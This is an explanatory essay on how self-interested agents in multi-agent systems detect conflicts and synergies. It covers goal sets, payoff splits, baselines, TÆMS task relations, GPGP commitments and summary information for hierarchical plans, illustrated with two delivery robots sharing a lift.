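# How self-interested agents discover conflicts and synergies by modelling one another's goals

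## Acting among agents whose goals are unknown

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers share an environment, and what one does can change what the others can do or how easily they can do it. The decision-makers may be robots in a warehouse, drivers at a junction, trading programs in a market or people in an office. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied such systems since about 1980, drawing heavily on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of their work starts once the agents already know they have something to settle. Researchers have given less attention to how the agents find this out. A robot that knows nothing about another robot's task cannot bargain with it over that task, keep out of its way or share a ride with it.

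### Agents, goals and payoffs

An *agent* is a program, robot or person that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *goal* is a state of the world that it tries to bring about. Many states can usually satisfy the same goal, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, describe a goal by the set of all states that satisfy it. In their example, a man wants to be at work. He can drive, call a taxi, walk or cycle, and his choice affects where his car ends up, but the set includes every state in which he is at work. Each of these options is a *plan*, the steps by which an agent intends to reach a goal.

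A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in every situation, including those a plan doesn't cover. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of methods for predicting other agents, Albrecht and Stone (2018) write P(aⱼ | H) for the probability that agent j chooses action aⱼ after the history H, where H is the sequence of observations up to the present. If one action has probability 1 after every history, the agent is deterministic, which makes it much easier to predict. People are seldom deterministic, because they make mistakes and sometimes randomise on purpose.

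An agent's *beliefs* are what it takes to be true of the world and of other agents, often with probabilities attached. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. When an agent doesn't know which outcome an action will bring, it can calculate the action's *expected payoff* by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. In game theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

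A *self-interested agent* acts for its own goals. It need not be hostile to other agents and may be indifferent to them. It cooperates readily when that serves its goals, but not otherwise. Unlike the members of a team, who all value the same outcome, self-interested agents each have their own payoff. In the systems that Zlotkin and Rosenschein study, the agents are designed without any overall measure of success, even an implicit one. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook chapter *Multiagent Framework*, add that each agent also has its own information about the world and about the others. These differences in goals and information cause separate kinds of problems.

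### Two robots and one lift

A small example with fixed numbers distinguishes the two. Amber and Blue are delivery robots that belong to different firms and share one goods lift. Amber has a load to take up. Blue is about to use the lift and is going either Up, with probability 0.4, or Down, with probability 0.6. Only Blue knows which. Amber can wait for Blue at the lift or take the ramp, which is slow but always available. The payoffs are as follows, with Amber's first.

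| | Blue bound Up (0.4) | Blue bound Down (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Amber waits | 10, 9 | 2, 8 |
| Amber takes the ramp | 6, 6 | 6, 5 |

The ramp gives Amber 6 whichever way Blue is going. If Amber waits at the lift instead and Blue is going Up, the two can ride together, and both do better than if Amber had taken the ramp. If Blue is going Down, Amber has to wait for the lift to go down and come back, and its payoff falls to 2. In either case Blue gains 3 if Amber waits, assuming Amber can hold the door while Blue loads.

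Amber knows these payoffs and these odds, and nothing else about Blue's errand. Its expected payoffs are:

- waiting: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2
- the ramp: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 6

So Amber takes the ramp. Given what it knows, this is the right choice, and it would remain so until the probability that Blue is going Up reached one half. But on four days in ten, Amber misses a *synergy*, an interaction from which the agents together can gain over a stated baseline, here the ramp. On those days Amber gets 6 when it could have had 10, and Blue gets 6 when it could have had 9. Both would willingly share the lift, and they miss the better outcome only because Amber doesn't know where Blue is going.

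### Noticing that there is an interaction

Amber's trouble is an example of a general problem. An *interaction* occurs when one agent's choice changes what another can achieve or how hard that is to achieve. An agent has to notice an interaction before it can negotiate over it, avoid it or exploit it. Durfee (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Coordination Needs in MultiAgent Systems*, treats noticing interactions as a problem in its own right. Researchers already had many techniques for sharing scarce resources and pursuing interdependent goals, but they understood less well how agents discover whom they should coordinate with and about what. The strategies that Durfee and his colleagues tried ranged from predicting interactions by exchanging abstract information in advance to learning from interactions as they occurred.

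Theories of negotiation tend to begin after this step. Zlotkin and Rosenschein analyse which deals exist between agents and what properties those deals have, and explicitly put off the computational question of how agents would find them. That is a fair division of labour, but a proof that a good deal exists is no evidence that two agents will find it.

Another of their examples shows why interactions are hard to find. A husband and wife share one car. On a weekday, each wants to get to work, and the best plan for each, considered alone, is to take the car, but they cannot both do so. The couple may do best if he drives her to her work and then goes on to his own, though he would not make this detour if he lived alone. At the weekend, he wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and she wants to drive to a baseball game. Her leaving clears the garage for him, so if he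 knows her plan, he doesn't need to move the car himself. In both cases, the interaction comes from a side effect of one person's plan on the other's (the car is gone). Neither plan shows this by itself, so somebody must compare the two to see it.

Where actions have no side effects, agents have to tell one another about their goals to discover synergies. Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast the couple with postmen who each have letters to deliver. One postman's round doesn't hinder another's or deliver another's letters by accident. A postman who could save himself a journey by handing over a letter therefore has to mention it, because the others can't learn about it by watching him.

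Missed synergies are harder to notice than conflicts. A *conflict*, an interaction that leaves at least one agent worse off than a stated baseline, tends to show up in the results. In the lift example, if Amber waits and Blue goes down, Amber's payoff of 2 is a sign that something went wrong. But if Amber takes the ramp, it gets 6 whether Blue was going up or down. However often it took the ramp, Amber could not tell from its own payoffs that it might sometimes have had 10. Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, a short survey of the field, notes that agents can gain from coordinating even where no conflict exists and each could have managed alone, and that deciding how to search for such gains and how much effort to spend on the search is difficult.

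The example makes Amber's task easier by assuming that Amber already knows that Blue exists, the two places Blue might be going, the odds of each, and all eight payoffs. A robot on its first day in the building would know none of this, and would first have to find out that the lift has another user.

A central coordinator could collect all the robots' errands and look for overlaps. Durfee warns in the magazine *Computer* that such schemes can degrade quickly as agents are added, because the coordinator can no longer process all the interactions among them. Ten robots make 45 pairs to check, and a hundred make 4,950. Separate firms may also be unwilling to share their robots' errands with a coordinator.

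### The benevolence assumption

Early distributed AI, the branch of artificial intelligence that divided a task among several programs, had little reason to consider unwilling agents. Researchers started with a problem, such as tracking vehicles across an area too wide for one sensor, and asked how a network of computers could solve it together. As Durfee and Rosenschein (1994) recount in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, these researchers naturally assumed that the computers would do what they were programmed to do. The best-known product of this period is the Contract Net, a procedure for assigning tasks. An agent with a task announces it to the network, every eligible agent replies with an honest estimate of how well it would do the task, and the agent with the best bid gets it. The procedure involves no payment and assumes that agents are willing to do one another's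 work.

Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, dropped the assumption that agents want to help and gave agents with different goals a mechanism for making deals. This let the agents coordinate more easily than in earlier models without communication. In certain types of interaction, communication also let them coordinate mutually beneficial activity that they could not have coordinated otherwise. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University* (2018), Rosenschein wrote that he and his colleagues had coined the term "benevolent agents" for the components of the older systems. He also claimed that their work was the first in AI to use game theory to analyse interactions among agents.

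Some people defended the old assumption that agents share goals. Durfee's 1992 survey reports their argument that builders can give artificial agents common goals, and that even opposing sports teams share the goal of a fair competition. The first point holds when one owner builds all the agents. *Working Together*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, explains that such an owner can design the agents to help one another whenever asked. But agents that represent different people or organisations, which the slides treat as the more general case, may further their own interests even when this harms others. Amber and Blue are of this kind, since they represent different firms. The second point is weaker, because sharing such a general goal leaves most decisions open. Durfee mentions specialists in marketing, design and manufacture who all want to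 make a good and profitable car but disagree about how to do it.

It is also hard to distinguish the two kinds of system from outside, because an observer who sees only the agents' behaviour cannot tell whether they share a goal. Durfee and Rosenschein observe that benevolent agents can distract each other and work at cross purposes, as people do when they get in each other's way while trying to help. In the Contract Net, an important task may go unclaimed because the best-suited agents are busy with tasks that others could have done.

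Even benevolent agents, then, still need discovery. Suppose that one firm owned both robots and cared only about the sum of their payoffs. Waiting for the lift would be worth 0.4 × 19 + 0.6 × 10 = 13.6 to the firm and taking the ramp 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 11 = 11.4, so Amber would wait, whereas a self-interested Amber with the same information takes the ramp. But whenever Blue was going down, the firm would get a total of 10 from waiting when it could have had 11 from the ramp, so it would still lose a little by not knowing Blue's destination. The firm could fix this more easily than rivals could, because its Blue would have every reason to announce its destination truthfully. A Blue that works for a rival gains 3 whenever Amber waits, so it has a motive to announce "Up" every time.

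### What a self-interested agent has to find out

An agent in Amber's position faces three questions, one of which is how to learn enough about the other agents. It may see their plans, infer their goals from their actions, or ask them. Albrecht and Stone call the result a *model* of the other agent, which they define as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action, its goal, or the class of behaviour it belongs to. They consider modelling most necessary where agents have no agreed protocol for communicating or coordinating.

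How much an agent needs to know about another also varies. Amber needs to know only Blue's destination, not its cargo, route or owner. An agent may need to know more in other cases, such as Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example of two cars approaching an intersection. Each driver can tell the other's goal from the lane the other car is in, but not how much the other values getting through first, and brief observation reveals little about that. Conventions can reduce what an agent needs to know. If everyone drives on the same side of the road, a driver can pass an oncoming car without knowing anything about the other driver's goal.

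Early results on how much modelling is practical are discouraging. An agent can represent another as a finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed number of internal states and acts according to its current state. Albrecht and Stone note that learning such a machine from observed behaviour, even approximately, is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the machines grow. When an agent infers goals from complicated hierarchies of actions, the number of hypotheses often grows exponentially. An agent with a deadline must stop well before its model is complete, and the other agents may have changed by the time it finishes.

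An agent can also choose not to model the others at all. Durfee's 1992 survey lists this among the strategies that researchers had tried. The agent treats everyone else as a source of noise that changes the world unpredictably, and responds to whatever situation it finds. This makes sense where coordination is impossible or not worth the trouble. Amber does much the same on the ramp when it treats Blue as a weighted coin and takes a guaranteed 6.

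## What makes an interaction a conflict or a synergy

When Blue is going down and Amber waits for the lift, Amber is 4 worse off than if it had taken the ramp. The robots clash over the use of the lift in the next few minutes, but their goals are compatible. Amber wants its load upstairs, Blue wants to be downstairs, and an hour later both can have what they want. Some researchers define conflict and synergy by how agents' plans affect each other, others by whether one outcome can satisfy all the agents' goals, and game theorists by payoffs. Two agents can be in conflict by one of these definitions but not by another.

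### How plans hinder and help each other

Von Martial (1992), in *Co-ordinating Plans of Autonomous Agents*, classified the relations between plans that agents make separately and then try to fit together as negative or positive. In a negative relation, the plans either compete for a resource or have incompatible effects. Some resources, like fuel, get used up, while others, like a lift, are only busy for a time, so agents can share them by taking turns. Effects are incompatible if, say, one plan needs a fire door open at noon and the other needs it shut. De Weerdt et al. point out in *Resource logic for plan merging* that combined plans may also deadlock because of the order of their steps, with each agent waiting for the other to act first.

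Von Martial's positive relations are equality, consequence and favour. *Discovering and Exploiting Synergy Between Hierarchical Planning Agents* (Cox and Durfee, 2002) illustrates the first two with a household example. One agent has to clean the kitchen and another has to clean all the floors in the house. Both plan to sweep the kitchen floor, which is a case of equality, so one of them can do it for both. The floor cleaner also moves the chairs to get at the floor. If the kitchen cleaner needs the chairs out of the way too, this is a case of consequence, because the floor cleaner moves them as a by-product of its own plan. The agents can also hinder each other. If the floor cleaner takes the shared broom to another room first, the kitchen cleaner has to wait for it.

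A favour is an action that an agent need not do itself and would be pleased to have another agent do. Decker (1995), in *Environment Centered Analysis and Design of Coordination Mechanisms*, discusses von Martial's standard example, in which one agent is going to the post office for stamps and another is going there to post a parcel. Either could run both errands and save the other a journey. But a self-service machine sells stamps, whereas parcels have to go over the counter, which takes longer. The agent with the parcel will be at the counter anyway and can buy the stamps with no extra wait. The agent buying stamps would have to join the slower queue and may not have time if its schedule is tight. An agent that knows only that a favour relation exists therefore cannot tell that the favour is easy in one direction and may be impossible in the other.

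Cox and Durfee's definition of synergy is narrower than von Martial's list. They say a synergy arises when part of one agent's plan happens to achieve effects that another agent also planned to achieve. This covers equality and consequence. Their program for comparing plans finds both but does not look for favours, so an agent that relies on it would detect the double sweeping but could still make an unnecessary trip to the post office.

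These categories say that one plan affects another without saying how much. Decker's thesis introduced TÆMS, a language for describing tasks, which puts numbers on the effects. Each basic task has a duration and a maximum quality, and a relation between tasks is a function that changes one or both. If task A *enables* task B, the maximum quality of B is zero until A is complete and its result has arrived. If A *facilitates* B, then B can go ahead without A but goes better with it. With d and q for B's original duration and quality, facilitation changes them to

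- new duration = d × (1 − φ_d × R)
- new quality = q × (1 + φ_q × R)

The constants φ_d and φ_q, both between 0 and 1, give the strength of the effect. R is the quality of the result from A that B's agent has when it starts B, divided by the highest quality A could have.

Suppose Blue's errand includes scanning a storeroom where Amber has to find a shelf. Amber's search takes 20 minutes without the scan, and φ_d is 0.5. If Amber has a perfect scan before it starts, the search takes 10 minutes, and with a scan of half the possible quality it takes 15. A scan that arrives after Amber has started makes no difference, because the formula counts only what Amber has when it begins. Agents can therefore benefit from this kind of synergy only if they find it before the task it would shorten begins.

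In the *hinders* relation, the opposite of facilitation, one task makes another slower or worse. Decker suggests using it to model distraction, when misleading information from one agent leads another to waste effort. He also shows that von Martial's notion of a favour needs no new formula, since any positive effect on another agent's task creates an opportunity for a favour.

None of this depends on what the agents want from each other. Decker and Lesser (1995) observe in *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* that a TÆMS description fits agents that are cooperative, hostile or self-interested. That makes the language widely usable, but the description leaves out whether a facilitating agent has any reason to facilitate. For example, Blue may have a perfect scan but not want to hand it over.

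### Whether one state can satisfy both goals

Whether two goals are compatible depends on the results the agents want, not the steps they take. A goal is a set of states, and two goals are compatible if at least one state is in both sets. Amber's goal includes every state in which its load is upstairs, wherever Blue is, and Blue's goal includes every state in which Blue has reached its destination, wherever Amber's load is. These sets overlap whether Blue is going up or down. But if one robot must have the fire door open at noon and the other must have it shut, no state satisfies both goals, so they are incompatible.

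Two agents whose goals overlap may still fail to agree, because reaching a state that satisfies both may take too much work. Suppose each agent values its goal at 10, and reaching such a state takes 24 units of work. However they divide the work, at least one agent must do 12 or more units, and a self-interested agent will refuse to do that much for a goal worth 10.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore classify encounters by the deals open to the agents. In a *cooperative* situation, some deal leaves both agents better off than they would be alone. In a *compromise* situation, both would rather be alone, but some deal is better for both than no deal. In a *conflict* situation, no deal is acceptable to both. They also allow for encounters in which one agent benefits from the other's presence while the other would rather be alone.

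The couple who share a car are in a compromise situation on a weekday, because each would prefer to have the car to themselves. At the weekend, she takes the car out, which clears the garage for him. He is then better off than if he lived alone, and she loses nothing.

Agents in a conflict situation can still have reason to work together. For example, two robots may need the same parking bay, which is blocked by a crate too heavy for either to move alone. Only one can have the bay, but they must move the crate together before either can use it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory includes deals in which the agents cooperate up to an intermediate state and then toss a coin to decide whose goal they will satisfy. Such a deal may well be worthwhile for both robots, since each gets a half chance of the bay in return for helping to move the crate.

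Agents can also depend on each other for goals they cannot achieve alone. Morgado and Gaspar describe a classification in which this dependence is *mutual* if two agents need each other for the same goal, like the robots moving the crate, and *reciprocal* if each needs the other for a different goal. The classification also records whose plans an agent used to infer the dependence. An agent that has considered only its own plans may think it depends on another agent when the other, looking at its own plans, would see an alternative.

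### The common and competing parts of a payoff

Goals in this sense are either satisfied or not, so they leave out differences that payoffs measure, such as delay and effort. In the lift example, both robots reach their goals in all four outcomes, but Amber's payoff ranges from 2 to 10.

In a *common-interest game*, the players receive equal payoffs in every outcome, so whatever is best for one is best for the other. In a *zero-sum game*, the payoffs always add up to the same total, usually zero, so one player can gain only what the other loses. Most encounters are *mixed-motive*, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Mixed-motive games vary widely, and *Prisoner's dilemma* and a few others are famous. *Archetypal games generate diverse models* sets out to relate the elementary games systematically, as reference points for cooperation and conflict.

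Kalai and Kalai split any two-player game into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part. If an outcome gives the first player a and the second player b, the common-interest part is (a + b)/2, which both players receive. The zero-sum part is (a − b)/2, which the first player receives and the second player loses. Adding the two parts gives a, and subtracting the zero-sum part from the common-interest part gives b, so the split loses no information. For Amber and Blue, the split is as follows.

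| | Payoffs (Amber, Blue) | Common part | Competing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue going up, Amber waits | 10, 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue going up, Amber takes the ramp | 6, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Blue going down, Amber waits | 2, 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Blue going down, Amber takes the ramp | 6, 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

If Blue is going up, Amber gains 4 and Blue gains 3 when Amber switches from the ramp to waiting. The common part rises by 3.5 and the competing part by 0.5, so nearly all of the gain is shared. If Blue is going down, Amber loses 4 and Blue gains 3 from the same switch. The common part falls by 0.5 and the competing part by 3.5, so the change is mostly a transfer from Amber to Blue, with a small loss to the pair.

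Amber's ignorance is a problem because Blue gains 3 from Amber's wait in both cases. Blue's preference for the wait therefore doesn't show whether both robots benefit or Blue gains at Amber's expense.

A weakness of the split is that it adds one agent's payoff to another's, which makes sense only if the two are in the same units. Doubling all of Blue's payoffs changes none of Blue's choices, since a rational agent's decisions don't depend on the scale of its payoffs. But when Blue is going down, Amber's waiting now raises the common part by 1, from 8 to 9, instead of lowering it by 0.5. If the payoffs are sums of money, the doubling describes a real difference, because Blue now gains 6 from Amber's wait and could pay Amber 5 to put up with it, leaving both ahead. If the payoffs only represent each robot's preferences, the change of sign has no meaning.

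The definitions also overlap in the doubled example. If synergy means that the agents' total payoff rises, Amber's wait is a synergy because it raises the total by 2, but it is also a conflict because Amber loses 4. Whether Amber will agree to wait depends on whether Blue can pay Amber. Self-interested agents that cannot pay each other will both agree only to outcomes that leave each of them better off. Cox and Durfee's household example raises the same issue. When both agents plan to do the same sweeping, either one can do it if they are benevolent, but Cox and Durfee suggest that self-interested agents might need some form of compensation to settle who does the work.

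### Cases where the definitions disagree

Two robots, Amber and Blue, arrive at the last free charger with low batteries. Each would say "I want to be charged by noon", but "I" refers to a different robot each time, so their goals differ. Amber's goal is the set of states in which Amber is charged by noon, and Blue's is the set in which Blue is. If there is time to charge only one of them, no state belongs to both sets, and the goals conflict. If both robots instead wanted the lobby clean, they would want the same state and their goals would be compatible. They could still disagree about who should clean it, but that would be a dispute over payoffs.

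The robots' plans conflict over the charger, and their goals are incompatible because each wants to be the one that charges, but they share an interest in settling who does. Suppose a robot gets 5 if it charges and 0 if it doesn't, and neither can charge if they block each other. The common part of their payoffs, which is the average of the two, is then 2.5 if either robot charges and 0 if they block each other.

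That shared interest can be much larger than the disagreement. For example, two couriers from rival firms might reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, each wanting to cross first. Only one can be first, so their goals are incompatible. Suppose the first across gets 4 and the second gets 1, but each gets −10 if they collide. The common part is 2.5 if they cross in either order and −10 if they collide, a difference of 12.5. The competing part is only 1.5 or −1.5, depending on who goes first. An agent that looked only at the goals would class the other courier as an opponent and miss that the most valuable thing the two can do is avoid a collision.

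By contrast, when Blue is going down, its goal is compatible with Amber's but their plans clash, at least if Amber insists on the lift. One of them can resolve this by changing its plan, and Amber has a tolerable alternative in the ramp. Changing plans does not always help two agents with incompatible goals, because a new route does not make the destination available to both. So when two plans clash, it is worth finding out whether the goals clash too before bargaining over who gives way.

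The definitions can also differ on whether plans have a synergy. Suppose sweeping its own floor would leave the kitchen cleaner 4 worse off, and the floor cleaner will sweep that floor anyway, but not for an hour. The plans have a synergy by Cox and Durfee's definition. But if waiting an hour would leave the kitchen cleaner 5 worse off, it loses 1 overall by dropping its own sweeping. Cox and Durfee acknowledge that merging plans can delay an agent that would have been quicker by itself, and that it makes each agent depend on the other to do its part. They add that searching for overlaps can use more resources than the overlaps save.

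### Better off than what?

So far, we have judged each interaction by comparing its outcome with an alternative, usually the ramp. "Worse off" and "gain" mean nothing until someone has chosen that alternative. One could also object that a free choice of baseline would let us call almost any interaction a conflict or a synergy. The lift shows how far the choice matters.

Whether an interaction is a synergy or a conflict can depend on the baseline. Suppose Blue is going up and Amber waits so that they can share the lift, which gives Amber a payoff of 10 and Blue 9. Each would get 6 by taking the ramp, so the shared ride is a synergy compared with the ramp. Now suppose that without Blue the lift would always be idle, so Amber could ride at once and get 14. Blue without Amber would still get 6, because nobody would hold the door. Compared with what each robot would get if the other were absent,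 the shared ride is a conflict, since Amber loses 4 and Blue gains 3, which lowers their total from 20 to 19.

In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's terms, Blue is glad Amber is there, while Amber would rather be alone. Their distinction between cooperation and compromise depends on comparing the encounter with being alone. An encounter that counts as a gain when compared only with "no deal" becomes a compromise when it is also compared with being alone.

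The phrase "acting alone" often causes confusion because it can refer to either baseline. It can mean that Amber ignores Blue while Blue keeps using the lift, in which case Amber gets 6 on the ramp, or that Blue is absent, in which case Amber gets 14. TÆMS is closer to the second meaning. Each task starts with the duration and quality it would have if no other task affected it, and Decker describes *hinders* as reducing a baseline performance and *facilitates* as raising it.

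A different problem with using "no agreement" as the baseline is that an agent can change it. Suppose that Blue is going down and threatens to jam the lift and block the ramp unless Amber waits and holds the door. If Blue carried out the threat, each robot would get 1, so Amber's payoff of 2 and Blue's of 8 look like a gain for both, even though Amber gets 4 less than it would by taking the ramp. A baseline that includes the threat therefore counts extortion as a synergy. It correctly describes the choice Amber faces after the threat, and Amber may even be rational to accept, but it leaves out the loss that Blue imposed by making the threat.

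The right baseline depends on the decision being made. When Amber is deciding whether to find out where Blue is going, the baseline is what Amber would do without finding out, which is to take the ramp. A building manager deciding whether to let a second firm's robots use the lift should compare the building with and without them. Two people who disagree over whether Blue and Amber are in conflict should first check that they are using the same baseline, because they may agree on every payoff.

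### What "potential" adds

If Amber takes the ramp, Amber and Blue do not meet, and neither the shared ride nor the wait for the lift's return happens. Before Amber chooses, both may still be possible. A *potential interaction* is one that will occur under some of the choices still open to the agents but not under others. Decker and Lesser include this idea in their definition of a coordination relationship, which holds when the *potential* actions of one agent are related to those of another. An agent mostly looks for potential conflicts and synergies, because once they have occurred, it is too late to avoid the conflict and the agents already have the synergy's benefit.

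Whether the household cleaners conflict can depend on a choice that one of them has not yet made. The floor cleaner can sweep or vacuum the kitchen. Sweeping requires the shared broom and may hold up the kitchen cleaner, while vacuuming leaves the broom free. The conflict is only potential until the floor cleaner decides, and the floor cleaner could remove it just by announcing that it will vacuum.

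*A typology of relationships and goals for coordination and regulation*, by Ashri, Luck and d'Inverno, offers a way to map potential interactions between agents without knowing their plans. It ignores how an agent reasons and considers only what its sensors and actuators can reach. An agent's *viewable environment* is the set of environmental features it could perceive, and its *region of influence* is the set it could change. If two agents' regions of influence overlap, each may be able to interfere with what the other is doing. Their viewable environments determine which agent would notice the interference. If neither can see the overlap, both should take particular care, because each could disrupt the other's work without knowing it.

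Amber and Blue overlap at the lift, since both can call it, hold its door and see which floor it is on. A third robot that works only in another building has no such overlap with Amber, so Amber can ignore it. Ruling out agents this way takes little work, and it is useful in a system where agents come and go and nobody can list all the interactions in advance. But the overlap at the lift is the same whether Blue is going up or down, so Amber cannot tell from it whether to expect a benefit or a loss.

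Ashri and his co-authors also use agents' goals to narrow down the possible relationships between them. They classify each goal by whether the agent can see the relevant part of the environment, change it, do both or do neither. An agent with *blind control* can bring about its goal but cannot check that it has succeeded, while one with *view control* can check but not act. If two agents share a goal and one has blind control and the other view control, the first should act and the second should verify. This makes it possible to identify a possible synergy from the agents' goal and capabilities, without comparing detailed plans. However, they say that agents will not enter into all the relationships the typology identifies, and may enter into some that it misses, because agents choose which goals to pursue and can pursue goals beyond their own reach with help from others.

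A potential interaction is also different from an uncertain one. The interaction at the lift is potential because Amber hasn't decided whether to wait, and uncertain because Amber doesn't know what Blue's errand is, although Blue already has one. If the errand is upstairs, Amber can create a synergy by waiting. If it is downstairs, they can't share a ride whatever Amber does, and waiting can only produce a conflict. Amber's probability of 0.4 is therefore the probability that a potential synergy exists. Amber can raise it to 1 or lower it to 0 by learning where Blue is going, but only before the lift doors close.

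## Finding interactions by comparing plans

If Amber could read Blue's plan, it would know whether Blue was about to ride up or down, and so whether to wait. Most plans are longer than Blue's and leave some choices open until the agent acts, so comparing them in full takes a lot of work. Agents may also prefer not to show their plans. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find interactions by comparing, and sometimes revealing, only part of each plan.

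### Schedules and commitments

In *partial global planning*, which Durfee and Lesser published in 1991, agents send one another their complete schedules at one fixed level of detail. Each agent can then see part of the overall plan and adjust its own work. The method grew out of work on networks of sensors that interpret data together, where two sensors with overlapping ranges can waste effort by working out the same result.

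Decker and Lesser designed a generalised version, GPGP, in which agents exchange less information and can work in other domains. When new tasks arrive, an agent first checks whether any task that only it knows about is related to a task that others also know about. It may learn that a relation exists without learning what the other task is. For example, an agent can tell from the layout of a sensor network that another sensor covers part of the same area and so must have a task related to its own. The agent then sends the related tasks to the agents concerned and can keep the rest to itself.

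Once agents know of a relation, they respond by making *commitments*, which are promises to complete a task, often by a deadline and to a minimum quality. For example, a storeroom scan would shorten Amber's search for a shelf, so Blue might commit to finishing the scan by minute 7. If messages take a minute to arrive, Amber schedules its search to start at minute 8. If both robots were planning the same scan, each would commit to it and tell the other. Both would then use the same rule to decide which of them does the scan, so the other could drop it without another message.

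Decker and Lesser compared three arrangements on 300 simulated episodes. Agents using all the GPGP mechanisms averaged 1.14 times the quality of uncoordinated agents and 85% of the quality of a central scheduler that could see every task. In 71% of episodes, coordination made no difference to quality, but the coordinated agents did much less work because they avoided duplication. Decker and Lesser did not want to put the uncoordinated agents at a disadvantage, so they kept deadlines loose and included few tasks that depended on other tasks. The simulations therefore probably understate the gain from coordination.

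GPGP has no general method for the first step, noticing that two tasks are related. Decker and Lesser treat this step as an action that takes a fixed amount of the agent's time, and a programmer has to write new code for it in each domain.

### Summarising what a plan needs and changes

Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, calculate such relations from the agents' plans. They assume that each agent has a *hierarchical plan*, in which abstract steps break down into more detailed ones. An *and* step requires the agent to carry out all the steps below it, while an *or* step requires it to choose one of them. At the bottom are *primitive* actions, which the agent can carry out directly. They attach *summary information* to each abstract step, listing what the step must or may need, use and change, whatever its details turn out to be.

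The running example is a factory with three managers. The production manager has to make a part called H, first making part G from parts A and B on either machine M1 or M2, then making H from G on M2. The facilities manager has to service both machines, which takes them out of use for a while. The inventory manager has to move other parts around the building. The three managers share two transports.

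A programmer states conditions only for the primitive actions, and the algorithm passes them up the hierarchy one level at a time. An *and* step requires anything that one of its substeps requires, unless an earlier substep is sure to supply it. A substep's effect becomes an effect of the whole step unless a later substep undoes it. Under an *or* step, a condition remains a *must* only if every option shares it, and otherwise becomes a *may*. Each condition also has a timing label, such as "first" if it has to hold at the start or "sometimes" if it has to hold at some point.

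For the plan to make H, part A must be available first. The plan *may* need machine M1, but the manager could use M2 for both jobs instead. Part G is not an outside need, because the plan makes its own.

The algorithm also marks machine M2 as a *may*, although nobody can make H without it. It looks only at the summaries one level down, where making G may end with M2 becoming free, which could supply the M2 that the next step needs. But M2 becomes free at that point only if the manager has already used it to make G, and the summaries don't record which conditions occur together. Clement and colleagues accepted this imprecision because tracking the combinations would amount to solving the planning problem that the summaries are meant to simplify. Marking a *must* as a *may* can leave open a question that a full search would settle, but it cannot make a dangerous pair of plans look safe.

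Suppose Blue's plan is "make the next delivery", with one branch for going up and one for going down. The summary at the top would show that Blue must use the lift and may end up either upstairs or downstairs. Amber would learn from this that the lift is about to be busy, but not whether it could share the ride. To find that out, Amber would have to ask for the next level down, where Blue would reveal which branch it has chosen.

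### Safe, impossible or undecided

Clement and colleagues also illustrate the calculation with a rover's power use. The rover can drive between two points by several routes, and its peak power use is 4 watts on some and 6 on others. If only 3 watts are available, no route will work. With 4 or 5 watts, the 4-watt routes will work, and with 6 watts the rover can take any route. A coordinator can therefore sometimes approve or reject the drive without knowing the route.

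The same reasoning applies to conditions such as "M2 is available". One plan *clobbers* another's condition if it makes the condition false when the other plan needs it to be true. If no plan *may* clobber a condition that another *may* need, the plans are certainly safe together, however the agents fill in the details. If one plan *must* clobber a condition that another *must* have, the plans certainly conflict. In every other case, it is undecided whether the plans conflict.

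When the algorithm reports that plans are "certainly in conflict", it is right, but it misses some combinations of plans that cannot all succeed. For example, one plan may be certain to spoil a condition that one of two other plans needs, but which of the two is uncertain. Neither pair is then certainly in conflict, yet the three plans cannot all succeed. Detecting every such case could require trying an exponential number of schedules, so Clement and colleagues leave these combinations undecided.

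A coordinator starts with the top-level plans. In the factory, it can't tell from these whether the plans conflict, because the managers may want the same machines and transports at the same time. The coordinator can then impose an order on the plans, rule out some of the *or* options, or ask for more detail. The simplest solution is to complete the facilities manager's plan first, then the production manager's, then the inventory manager's. This order is certainly safe and leaves the production manager free to use either machine for G, but only one manager works at a time.

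Looking deeper lets the managers overlap their work, at the price of a longer search:

| Level of detail | Search time (CPU seconds) | Time to complete all plans |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.9 | 210 |
| Intermediate | 69 | 180 |
| Deeper | 667 | 170 |

The first extra 67 seconds of search cut the completion time by 30 units, and the next 598 seconds cut it by only 10. Whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on how those 10 units compare with the extra computing time, and on how often the factory will reuse the schedule.

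When the coordinator looks at plans in more detail, it first expands those involved in the most threats, since the details of an unthreatened plan are unlikely to matter. It works first on the partial solution with the fewest threats left.

### How much the summaries save

For a hierarchy with n plans and c conditions on each, deriving all the summaries takes at most on the order of n²c² operations. In the worst case, checking one arrangement of the plans for threats takes about the same amount of computation at every level, because the abstract plans are fewer but have longer lists of conditions. Working at a more abstract level saves computation because there are fewer arrangements to try. If every step has b substeps, there are bⁱ steps at level i, and the number of arrangements grows as k^(bⁱ), where k is a constant that reflects the number of ways to resolve a conflict.

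With b = 2 and k = 2, the number of arrangements grows from 16 at level 2, where there are 4 steps, to about 4.3 billion at level 5, where there are 32. Clement and colleagues call the saving doubly exponential, because the number of steps is itself exponential in the depth. The saving depends on finding an acceptable solution before reaching the bottom level.

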